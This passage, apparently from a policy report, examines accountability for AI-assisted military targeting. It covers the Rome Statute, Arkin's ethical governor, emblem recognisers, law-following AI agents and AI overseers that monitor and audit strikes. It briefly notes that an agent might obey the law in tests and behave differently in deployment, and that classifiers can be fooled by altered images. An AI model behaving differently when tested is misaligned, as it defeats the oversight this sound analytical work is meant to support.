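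The list of candidates is too short because it omits the officials who bought the weapon, the lawyers who reviewed it, the general who set the pace of approvals and the state itself. GIGA regards accountability as murky because it is spread over so many people. That is a real problem, but it differs from Sparrow's because people are still to blame, though a court may struggle to divide the blame among ten people who each contributed a little.

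Sparrow's point about designers holds only for honest ones, since a company that hid poor test results has not given fair warning. His point about commanders depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. A commander who knows that a munition picks the wrong target one time in 20, and sends it over a town anyway, has knowingly risked other people's lives, as drunk drivers do. The responsibility gap remains only when a commander took every reasonable precaution with a well-tested weapon that then failed in a way nobody foresaw.

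The December draft also declares that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which hardly anyone disputes. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further and maintains that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Control makes it easier to find somebody responsible, but criminal law can leave a gap in accountability even when a person approved the target.

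### An officer who approves a wrong target

Scharf and Bazzy imagine software that flags a building in a crowded district as a weapons store because of its size, heat and the activity around it. Missiles destroy it within minutes, but displaced families had been sheltering there. We assume here that an officer approved the strike and that the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction, though it often would not. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, so the court could examine the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

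The Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, the accused must normally have acted with both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and they know a fact if they are aware of it. The officer meant to hit the building but believed it held weapons. Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact that removes the required state of mind, and its text does not require the mistake to be reasonable.

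Some courts have accepted less than full knowledge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in General Stanislav Galić's case that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, could suffice for the crime of attacking civilians. Judges of the International Criminal Court held in the *Bemba* case in 2009 that Article 30 of the court's statute does not cover recklessness. Whether the officer is convicted may therefore depend partly on which court hears the case.

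| What the officer thought | Rome Statute | A court that accepts recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the building was a shelter | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspected it and approved without looking | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Never considered it, though a careful officer would have | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Checked carefully, but the evidence was misleading | Not guilty | Not guilty |

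Automation bias typically puts an officer in the third row. Officers who trust the software more are less likely to suspect a problem, which makes them harder to convict.

This is more complicated for whoever runs the campaign. If a tenth of the software's targets are wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors, each strike has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, but the chance of at least one mistake in 44 strikes is 99 per cent. A commander who knows the error rate is practically certain that the campaign will hit civilians, but doesn't know which strike will do so. A prosecutor could argue that this consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that nobody chose civilians as its object.

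Proportionality cases do not need that argument. In 2023 Israel used an experimental audio tool to locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, officers approved the strike despite warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. If those reports are right, the software's opacity hardly matters, because the officers could foresee heavy civilian losses. A court would have to decide whether those foreseeable losses were clearly excessive.

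Article 28, on command responsibility, makes commanders liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The commander must have known, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crime or about to, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30 sets. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an officer who made an honest mistake committed none, so the officer's superior is not liable under it, even if the superior was careless.

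### Proposals to widen liability

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close this gap by treating decision-support software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to "train" it by testing and correcting it, intervene when it goes wrong, and discipline the people behind it after a violation. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders, and everyone in this larger group could be liable for what they should have known.

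Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, rejects calling people "commanders" of AI. Command responsibility assumes subordinates who can understand orders, form intentions and respond to discipline, and software can do none of these. He would instead prosecute operators, programmers and decision-makers directly for their own acts. His objection is sound as a reading of the Statute, which also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. But direct prosecution is again subject to Article 30, under which an officer who was only careless cannot be convicted.

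Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the court convicted in 2014 for supplying weapons and support to fighters who committed murder in an attack on the village of Bogoro. The comparison is weak because those fighters intended their crimes and Katanga knew it, whereas a targeting program has no intent. If the officer was honestly mistaken, there is no guilty principal for anyone to assist.

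They also hope that accessory liability would stop developers from avoiding knowledge of their own systems' faults. It would do so only if courts convicted people for what they *should* have known, because a rule that requires actual knowledge lets developers escape liability by not looking for faults.

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would hold a person responsible for contributing to the harm whatever they knew or intended. Other scholars have tried to derive strict liability from the broadest form of "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine that holds members of a criminal group responsible for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, that the International Criminal Court has never applied it, and that the Cambodian war crimes tribunal found no basis for the doctrine in the law of the 1970s.

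National legislation looks more promising. A parliament could make it an offence to approve an attack recklessly, or to field a targeting system with gross negligence, without waiting for a treaty or relying on judges to extend old doctrines. The legislation would have to define the required care. A political declaration on military AI already calls on commanders to exercise "appropriate care", which *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes to mean conscious decisions informed by how the system works, the user's training on it, the target and its surroundings, and the law.

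### Blaming the nearest person

A lower threshold for guilt risks putting too much blame on human operators. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators even though a light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was open.

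A later case shows how unevenly blame can fall even when the operator was at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The analyst who has 20 seconds for each name is in a worse position than that driver, because even close attention would not have supplied the missing evidence. Scharf and Bazzy accept that liability should not stop at analysts who served as "rubber stamps", and they want it to extend to the commanders who authorised such cursory reviews. Article 30 would probably protect the analyst from an international conviction, but not from dismissal or a reprimand, which require less proof.

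Engagement records could shift more of the blame onto junior staff. A glass box that stores the analyst's key, hands and approval documents the most junior decision in great detail but omits the general who demanded more targets. A fair record would also include the daily quota, the number of reviewers on duty, the score at which a person became a target, and any refused requests for a new image.

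### The state as the responsible party

International law can hold a state responsible without finding any individual guilty. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve AI. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. If a state's forces carry out an unlawful attack, the state is responsible whether the fault lay with the analyst, the general or the programmer. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars for violations during its military intervention there, without convicting any soldier.

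Holding a state responsible still requires a breach, and the state can argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Kgomosotho argues that this excuse is only for humans, who can exercise judgement and good faith, and that a machine's misidentification is not a "mistake" in the legal sense. If courts agreed, states could not use their software's errors as an excuse. A more modest argument, which does not depend on a theory of what machines can do, is that an army breaches its own duty of precaution when it fields a poorly tested system or gives reviewers no means of checking it.

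Victims have few places to bring such a claim. The International Court of Justice hears claims only from states, and only with the consent of the states involved, while national courts generally grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do. When states do pay, they often do so without admitting liability. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States, which agreed in a 1996 settlement to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

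The other obstacle is that the attacking state usually holds all the evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference when its opponent had exclusive control of the place where the harm occurred. But when Britain withheld naval orders in the same case, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. A treaty on engagement records would therefore need an explicit rule that a missing or altered record counts against the state that should have kept it.

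## Legal limits built into the weapon

Trials and compensation come after an unlawful attack. Some engineers want to prevent the attack with software inside the weapon that would block the command to fire. Such software is an AI overseer, a system that restrains or checks another AI system. It would keep working when jamming cuts the weapon off from its operator.

The best-known design is the "ethical governor". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his team built a prototype in 2009 with US Army funding. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The rest of the robot finds targets and generates proposed attacks. The governor allows or blocks each attack before the weapons can fire.

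### How the ethical governor works

The governor receives the robot's proposed attack, its sensor reports, outside intelligence from a military network, and a set of written rules. The sensor reports give each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and the certainty of that classification. People set the minimum certainty before the mission. The governor converts all this into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone", and recomputes them for each proposed attack.

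Arkin's team wrote the rules as two types of constraint. A prohibition lists conditions under which the robot must not fire. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, becomes "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark", and it blocks the attack if both parts are true. An obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", lists conditions under which the robot's orders require an attack. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, which are an army's instructions on when to use force. Prohibitions may come from those instructions or from the law of war.

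The robot may fire only if it passes these tests in order:

1. A person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and the attack serves a military need.
2. The certainty about the target, *λ*, is at least the minimum, *τ*.
3. None of the prohibitions *F*₁ to *F*ₙ applies.
4. At least one of the obligations *O*₁ to *O*ₘ applies.
5. Some weapon and release point keep the expected harm acceptable.

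In logical notation, tests 2 to 4 require (*λ* ≥ *τ*) ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₙ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₘ), so one prohibition overrides any number of obligations. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

For the last test, the program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon could destroy the target. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital. For the remaining points, it estimates casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the point with the lowest total. It then checks a table to see whether that much harm is acceptable given the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level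 5 high. If the harm is too great, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

The law doesn't provide such a table, so people have to set its values beforehand, as they would under Schmitt's scheme for valuing enemy tanks. Arkin's team used invented values.

### Two engagements in a simulator

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. The drone's controller tried to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

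In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. It identified them with enough certainty, but the rule on cultural landmarks applied, so the governor blocked the attack without reaching the later checks. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) traces the case to a 2006 press report about a group of Taliban whom the US military had declined to bomb.

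That rule is stricter than the law. Additional Protocol I protects monuments and places of worship that form part of a people's heritage. Many cemeteries do not fit that description, and soldiers standing in an ordinary one remain lawful targets. The programmers erred on the side of restraint here, but their error shows that turning a legal rule into two conditions is a legal decision.

The other test involved a convoy with a hospital to its west, a block of flats to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The drone identified the convoy inside a kill zone. It had orders to engage convoys, and no prohibition applied. The governor then tried release points for a guided bomb and rejected those that would damage the hospital or the flats. It chose one that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and cleared the drone to fire.

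In the simulation, the program chose a bomb that had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. Four Hellfires would together have had a 59 per cent chance if each shot was independent. A lawyer might ask why the program didn't use the missiles, since planners with a duty to minimise civilian harm would compare the two weapons. The program doesn't compare them because it stops at the first weapon that passes.

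Both tests show that the logic works when the inputs are right. Arkin's team assumed sensors would be able to identify targets accurately, and neither test involved a real drone or a deceptive enemy. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department meant to use the design, since researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback".

### Accepting responsibility and overriding the governor

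Before a mission, the operator must tick off each obligation, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type their name to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues offer this as an answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap. It identifies someone to hold responsible, but typing a name gives the operator no extra control over what the robot does, so the operator could become another of Elish's crumple zones. The team's feasibility test, in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user, confirmed that the right warnings appeared but did not measure whether warnings change what soldiers do.

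During the mission, people can overrule the governor in either direction:

| Governor's setting | Override | Result | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Robot cannot fire | Nobody |
| Do not fire | Yes | Robot can fire | Two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and a superior |
| Fire | No | Robot can fire | Nobody |
| Fire | Yes | Robot cannot fire | The operator alone, at once |

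The operator can permit a forbidden attack only after reading and acknowledging each rule it would break. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues took the idea of an exception from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that leaders might override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The law contains no such general exception. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave this override out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

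The override in the table also creates a danger that is easy to miss, because it reverses whatever the governor's setting is. Suppose the operator uses it to stop an attack, and a second later the governor detects an ambulance and changes its own setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that setting too, and the robot can fire. A real weapon would need a separate stop control that nothing else could reverse.

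### Whose rules, and which facts

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks the comparison with Watt's governor is dangerously misleading. A factory owner wants the engine to run safely and so has every reason to keep its governor working, but an army may gain from the very attack that an ethical governor would block. The ethical governor also follows rules set by designers who work for one side. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

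He gave examples in a German interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. The military writes the rules of engagement itself, and the program code is secret, so neither the public nor the enemy can check what the robot will do. He also thought the rules contradicted each other. Rules for the Kosovo conflict protected civilian objects but, as he read them, made any aircraft under enemy control in enemy airspace a target, including airliners. However, the governor tests prohibitions first and would spare any airliner that its sensors recognised, which weakens this example.

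Matthias's point about disobedience is harder to answer. Soldiers in Nazi Germany and during the Arab Spring saved lives by refusing to shoot. Arkin and colleagues say that a robot must also refuse unlawful orders, but their robot can refuse only what its list of constraints covers. A government planning a massacre could edit that list much more easily than it could change every soldier's conscience. Matthias admitted to Reisener and Lehr that a machine might in principle behave better than soldiers if independent people built it, the code was public and everyone agreed on the rules, but he did not expect any of these conditions to be met.

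Even an honest designer has to deal with facts that the sensors cannot detect. A prohibition blocks an attack only if the governor has evidence that it applies. If no map shows a clinic and no camera recognises it, the prohibition is not triggered, and the missing information has the effect of permission. The law, by contrast, presumes civilian status when there is doubt. The certainty threshold covers doubt about the target but not about its surroundings. Designers could require recent evidence that nothing protected is nearby, though this would block many lawful attacks. Other facts, such as a ceasefire agreed an hour ago or prisoners inside a closed lorry, may never reach the weapon.

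Arkin compares robots with how soldiers actually behave in war, not with perfection, and he is convinced that robots can do better. Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot has no need to defend itself, so it can put civilian lives ahead of its own survival, which a frightened soldier may be unable to do. Matthias concedes that reprogramming can reliably stop a machine from repeating a particular error, while prison often fails to reform a person. But every copy of the weapon may make the error before anyone finds it. Arkin's comparison is the right test for people who want human control because of its results. The simulations can't show whether robots would do better, because they did not compare the robot with soldiers in the same situations.

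### Recognising only the clear cases

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a much simpler system, which they call minimally just AI. People choose the target in the usual way. The weapon is built to recognise a short list of protected things, such as the red cross emblem, known hospitals and religious sites, and signs of surrender. If one of these unexpectedly appears in the target area, the weapon aborts the attack. It does not judge proportionality or decide that an attack is required. One of their examples is a guided bomb that strikes a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses.

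Arkin's governor clears a robot to attack targets the robot has found, so an error in the governor can kill people nobody meant to attack. Galliott and Scholz would use software only to cancel attacks that people had already ordered. If the recogniser misses an emblem, the weapon does what an ordinary weapon would have done. A false alarm wastes a munition, which matters most when soldiers are relying on the strike to survive. The simpler design also does less than Arkin's, since it would not cancel an attack on a man in civilian clothes carrying a crate, who displays no emblem. It would protect a school only if the school is on the weapon's map or the software recognises it from the camera image.

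Galliott and Scholz want such recognisers to become a recommended standard in weapons reviews, with shared code and images so that poorer armies could afford them. Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, makes a similar case for recognising surrender, including in decision-support software. In one of his scenarios, a man stops fighting and raises his hands, but the software has no category for surrender and reports him as "still present in threat zone". The operator relies on the report and authorises the strike. Nardacci, who founded an advocacy group on the subject, does not argue that the law already requires such a recogniser. He proposes that unclear cases go to a person or stop the attack, though a munition without a radio link could not refer them to anyone and would have to stop the attack.

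An enemy could exploit this by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids. Strictly, Article 37 covers using such a trick to kill, injure or capture someone, and Article 38 forbids misusing the emblem. Neither will stop an enemy who ignores the law. Galliott and Scholz also give a better, practical answer, which is that the weapon reacts only to protected signs that planners did not expect. If planners check a depot's emblem against the Red Cross's records and find that it is false, they can still attack the depot. This works for buildings but hardly for a lorry painted that morning, or for a soldier who pretends to surrender until the drone has passed. If such tricks became common, commanders would be tempted to switch the recogniser off, and people who were really surrendering would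 lose its protection.

Someone could also fool the software without fooling people. Researchers put marks resembling wear on stop signs and made an image classifier label every one as a speed limit sign. The same method might hide a real red cross from a weapon, or make the weapon detect one that isn't there. Galliott and Scholz cite another team whose software recognised the altered signs every time, because it first had to find the sign in a whole scene. The earlier experiment used images cropped by hand. Galliott and Scholz accept that this needs more research.

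### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Arkin's governor and the Australian recogniser both depend on rules that programmers wrote in advance. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rules are no longer necessary, because language models can read laws as people wrote them, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. How accurately they apply the law of war is a separate question. The paper proposes that AI agents able to match human experts at computer work should serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws for them, even on direct orders. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their users whenever doing so benefits the users and the henchmen expect to get away with it.

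O'Keefe and colleagues consider the case for law-following AI strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from liability afterwards. Much like Matthias, they fear that a government staffed by obedient machines could abuse its power more easily than one that needs people to carry out its orders. Matthias wanted to keep machines out of such decisions, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents and to require proof that the agents follow the law before a government may use them. An army would still want to pass that test with as little effort as possible, so much would depend on who ran it.

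The proposal covers computer work but not robots, so in war it fits the staff work before a strike better than the weapon itself. An agent compiling a target list might refuse an order to delete hospitals from the list of protected sites. Unlike Arkin's governor, it could handle an order that no programmer had foreseen. But Arkin's team deliberately kept opaque machine learning out of the governor so that people could inspect every rule, and nobody can inspect a language model's interpretation of Article 57 that way. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws an agent must follow and how much legal risk it may take. An agent that refused every doubtful strike would be useless to an army, but if it tolerated some risk, someone would have to set the threshold.

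In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into such agents, because an agent might obey the law in tests and behave differently in use. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) modestly describes law-following AI as "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology".

### Measuring whether a weapon can comply

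DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is trying to find out through its ASIMOV programme whether anyone can measure such compliance. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, among them Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. They are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. They are not building weapons or the software that controls them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The programme runs for 24 months in two phases, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

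Arkin is working on one of these projects with colleagues at Penn State and Lockheed Martin. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a way to score a weapon on each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. The method breaks the claim that a weapon acts ethically into smaller and smaller claims until some can be tested directly against evidence. Part of the evidence comes from running the weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, such as the 2009 example of the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark qualities beyond what the law requires, such as "A" for a deliberate effort to reduce civilian casualties.

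The paper gives no scores for any weapon. When scores appear, how testers combine the results will matter a great deal, because a good average over 10,000 simulated missions could hide a few dozen unlawful strikes. Testers would also have to vary the errors in the weapon's information about the scene, for instance by leaving the hospital off its map. DARPA has promised to do the work in public and intends to let anyone use the tools. Outsiders might then see how a weapon was tested even if its code stayed secret, which would partly answer Matthias's complaint.

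## A second AI that checks the first

Arkin's governor and the Australian emblem recogniser are parts of the weapons they restrain. An AI overseer can also be a separate system with its own data, like an outside auditor. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued for such systems in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016). Most of their examples are civilian, but several of the roles they describe make sense in war.

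### The Etzionis' guardians

The Etzionis gave three reasons why people cannot oversee AI alone. A system that keeps learning after its release may drift away from what its programmers intended, and no person can follow the changes as they happen. Many systems are also opaque, sometimes because the owner keeps them secret and sometimes because even the programmers cannot trace how they work. Finally, these systems make numerous choices without asking anyone. The Etzionis therefore proposed "AI Guardians" with different tasks:

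- An *interrogator* finds out why a system behaved as it did. If one manufacturer's drones keep crashing, a buyer could use an interrogator to learn whether the cause was sabotage, a design flaw or the drone's own AI.
- An *auditor* reviews a system's decisions, such as treatment recommendations that hospital doctors hardly dare to overrule.
- A *monitor* runs alongside the system. In a self-driving car, it would stop the car from learning to speed by copying human drivers.
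- An *enforcer* acts on violations. If hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer warns the contractor. If the contractor does nothing, the enforcer alerts its clients or suspends its security clearance.
- An *ethics bot* works out its owner's moral preferences from past behaviour and steers the owner's devices accordingly.

The ethics bot is poorly suited to war because a bot trained on a commander's past strikes would reproduce that commander's tolerance for civilian deaths, whatever the law required.

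A guardian does not have to be more intelligent than the system it oversees. The Etzionis compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects but very reliable. The comparison works for some military limits, since a device can check a drone's position against a line on a map without understanding warfare. It works less well when the first system mistakes a school for a barracks. To catch that error, the second system must be better at recognising schools or have better information.

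The Etzionis want people to have the final say and every AI system, including the guardians, to have an off switch. This is hard to reconcile with their first argument, because someone who cannot follow what an AI system is doing may also not notice when its guardian fails. *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) quotes their later name for the arrangement, "a tiered decision-making system". In an army, the top tier would be a commander, and the AI in the middle would send the commander only the cases that need a decision.

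### Four kinds of check

AI could check a strike at several points. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. Real-time oversight can stop a single output before it does harm, while systemic oversight uses data from days or weeks to correct the system or the organisation around it. The table applies this difference in timing to four kinds of AI overseer.

| Overseer | Input | Output | Timing | Who acts on it |
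|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal adviser | Target file, damage estimate, rules of engagement, legal texts | Specific doubts and missing evidence | Before approval | Commander and human lawyer |
| Civilian-harm checker | Old and new images, live video, lists of protected sites | An alert showing what it found and where | From planning until impact | Analyst or operator, or the weapon if it can pause by itself |
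| Mission monitor | Approved limits, and the weapon's position, target and software version | Permission, a halt or a referral to a person | During the mission | The weapon at once, then its operator |
| Auditor | Records of many strikes | Patterns and suspicious cases | Days to months later | Commanders, inspectors and investigators |

### The legal adviser

An AI legal adviser would check the file on a proposed strike against the law and the army's own rules. Its most useful output would be doubts that staff can investigate, such as "the newest image is eight days old" or "the damage estimate counts nobody in the annex". A verdict of "lawful", or a score such as 94 per cent, gives them nothing to investigate and encourages automation bias.

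Such a system could also help a few lawyers cope with a thousand targets by putting the most doubtful files first. But files without a warning might then never reach a lawyer. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, could fill gaps in human thinking that lead to civilian harm. But it says armies should use them to supplement analysts, not replace them.

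The instructions matter as much as the model. A language model told to find reasons against a strike can expose a weak case, whereas one told to draft the legal justification from the same file produces paperwork that makes a weak case look stronger.

### The civilian-harm checker

A system that only looks for civilians has a narrower task than a legal adviser, and there is better evidence about the mistakes it would have to catch. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years of military operations, each of which followed at least one of 12 pathways to harm. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) draw on CNA's research to propose starting with four functions, each aimed at a known human failure.

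Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before an attack, so they may not notice someone walking towards it until it is too late to divert the weapon. In Afghanistan, forces learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. Software could watch the wider area the whole time and alert the operator.

Planners use images taken at one moment to estimate civilian harm, and the attack may follow weeks later. Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process for checking whether anything had changed in between. Software could compare the planners' images with the latest ones and flag changes such as extra cars beside a building.

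A drone may follow the right lorry out of a depot, lose it in traffic and start following a similar one. Software could warn the crew that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they identified.

A second AI can check for protected symbols such as the red cross. Crews who are concentrating on a threat can miss these symbols, and infrared cameras make colours harder to tell apart. The checker alerts the operator or the chain of command and leaves the decision to them, whereas Galliott and Scholz's weapon aborts the attack itself.

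Lewis and Ilachinski apply these ideas to a real strike. On 29 August 2021 an American drone destroyed a car in Kabul because the military mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a suicide bomber. The strike killed ten civilians, including children. An alert about people entering the courtyard might have given the decision-makers time to look again, especially if it had paused the attack automatically. Software could also have put the driver's movements in context. The military counted visits to suspected enemy sites but had no process for identifying visits that suggested a driver was harmless, such as the car's stop at the aid organisation's premises.

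These tools might have prevented the deaths, but they would have depended on the same cameras. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) reports that the US Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. Software can warn about children in a courtyard only if the video is clear enough to distinguish them.

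The Minab school strike looks like a clearer case for comparing images. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring military base and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but that the intelligence behind the strike still treated it as part of the base. Software can detect changes such as a new fence through the middle of a compound, but this helps only if someone gives it a recent image and has time to act on the alert.

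### The mission monitor

A mission monitor compares what a weapon is doing with what a commander approved. It needs the limits on area, time and type of target in a form that software can apply, and the power to block the weapon's next action. Unlike Arkin's governor, it can work without any legal rules. If the commander approved an unlawful mission, a monitor that checks only the mission's limits will let the weapon carry it out.

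The monitor should have its own source of information where possible. If it relies on the weapon's own satellite receiver, an enemy who feeds that receiver a false position makes both wrong about where the weapon is.

A monitor can also reduce an AI's autonomy in stages. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) models a cyber and physical attack on a coastal city's air-defence network. In the model, the AI loses autonomy as conditions become more uncertain. But when many civilians are present, trust in the AI collapses too quickly for the oversight process to reduce its autonomy gradually, so it loses autonomy abruptly. Although this result comes from the equations the modellers chose and not from a weapon, it suggests a practical problem, because an operator who suddenly has to make every decision may not know what the AI was doing a minute earlier.

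### The auditor

An AI auditor examines strikes after they happen, so it can't save anyone in them, but it can find patterns of error that a single case wouldn't reveal. One attack based on a nine-day-old image may be excusable, but if half of a headquarters' attacks rely on images that old, its procedures need to change. The auditor could read thousands of engagement records and show investigators where to look.

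The second AI could also do the work of the Etzionis' interrogator. Given the recorded images and the exact version of the software, it could run the identification again with one detail changed. If the software no longer classifies a building as a weapons store after the second AI removes a parked lorry from the image, investigators learn that the classification depended on the lorry.

All this requires that records survive and that the audited unit does not control the auditor. Nayak and colleagues' scoring scheme for cyber weapons gives full marks for auditing only if the system logs every action, the state keeps the logs and a body outside the unit can review them. A headquarters that chose which records to give its own auditor would not meet that standard, however good the software was.

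### One strike through all four

In the earlier example, an army suspects that the enemy keeps shells in a roadside warehouse. The army plans to send a munition that can circle before it attacks. It may strike only within 300 metres of the warehouse, and only between 2:30 and 3:10 a.m.

The AI legal adviser reads the file. It finds that the intercepted calls and lorry movements support the claim that the enemy is using the building, but the newest image is eight days old and the damage estimate assumes the site is empty. A human lawyer agrees that both points matter, and the commander orders a new drone flight.

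At nine the harm checker compares the new images with the old ones. Two minibuses now stand behind a grain shed 60 metres to the north. An analyst looks more closely and finds families sheltering in the shed. The planners choose a smaller warhead, move the aim point to the south end of the warehouse and re-estimate the harm. The commander judges the remaining risk proportionate and approves the attack at one o'clock.

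At 2:48 jamming cuts the radio link and shifts the munition's satellite position reading by 900 metres. The munition finds a similar warehouse near a farm, and its recognition software reports a 96 per cent match. The monitor calculates the position separately, from landmarks below, and blocks the attack because the building is outside the approved circle. The munition turns back. At 3:02 it reaches the right warehouse, but the checker on board detects someone crossing the yard and pauses the attack. The person leaves, and the munition strikes at 3:05. If the yard had stayed occupied until 3:10, the munition would have had to abandon the attack.

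A month later the auditor reads the records of 60 flights in which jamming affected the same type of munition. The monitor blocked an attack on the wrong building in nine of them, and eight of those nine munitions carried the latest software. An inspector withdraws that version until engineers have found the fault. The auditor also lists 40 cases in which analysts at headquarters dismissed a civilian-harm alert in less than five seconds. An army might be less keen to act on that finding, because it concerns the analysts rather than the software.

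The checks worked here because each used information that the targeting software lacked or ignored. If the families had been inside the warehouse, with no vehicles outside, all four systems might have missed them.

Checks can also stop lawful strikes by mistake. If any of three checks can stop a strike before impact, and each wrongly stops 5 per cent of lawful strikes, together they stop about 14 per cent, assuming that their errors are independent. An army may accept that rate when the target is a warehouse, but is unlikely to when it is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

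### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes in detail how a mission monitor might work. Natasha Blycha and colleagues call their design the Autonomy Under Law Architecture and intend it for companies and governments as well as armed forces. Most of the team work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the design, so they have a commercial interest in it.

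The basic idea is to turn a mission plan into a legal instrument that a machine can apply:

1. A planner writes the plan in the usual military format and adds rules for software. Each rule belongs to a paragraph of the plan and states a condition, what the system may or may not do, and whom it must notify.
2. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature. This ties the plan to one registered system and records who set its limits.
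3. Before launch, the rules that must work without a radio link go onto a separate chip inside the vehicle. Other rules stay on computers at headquarters.
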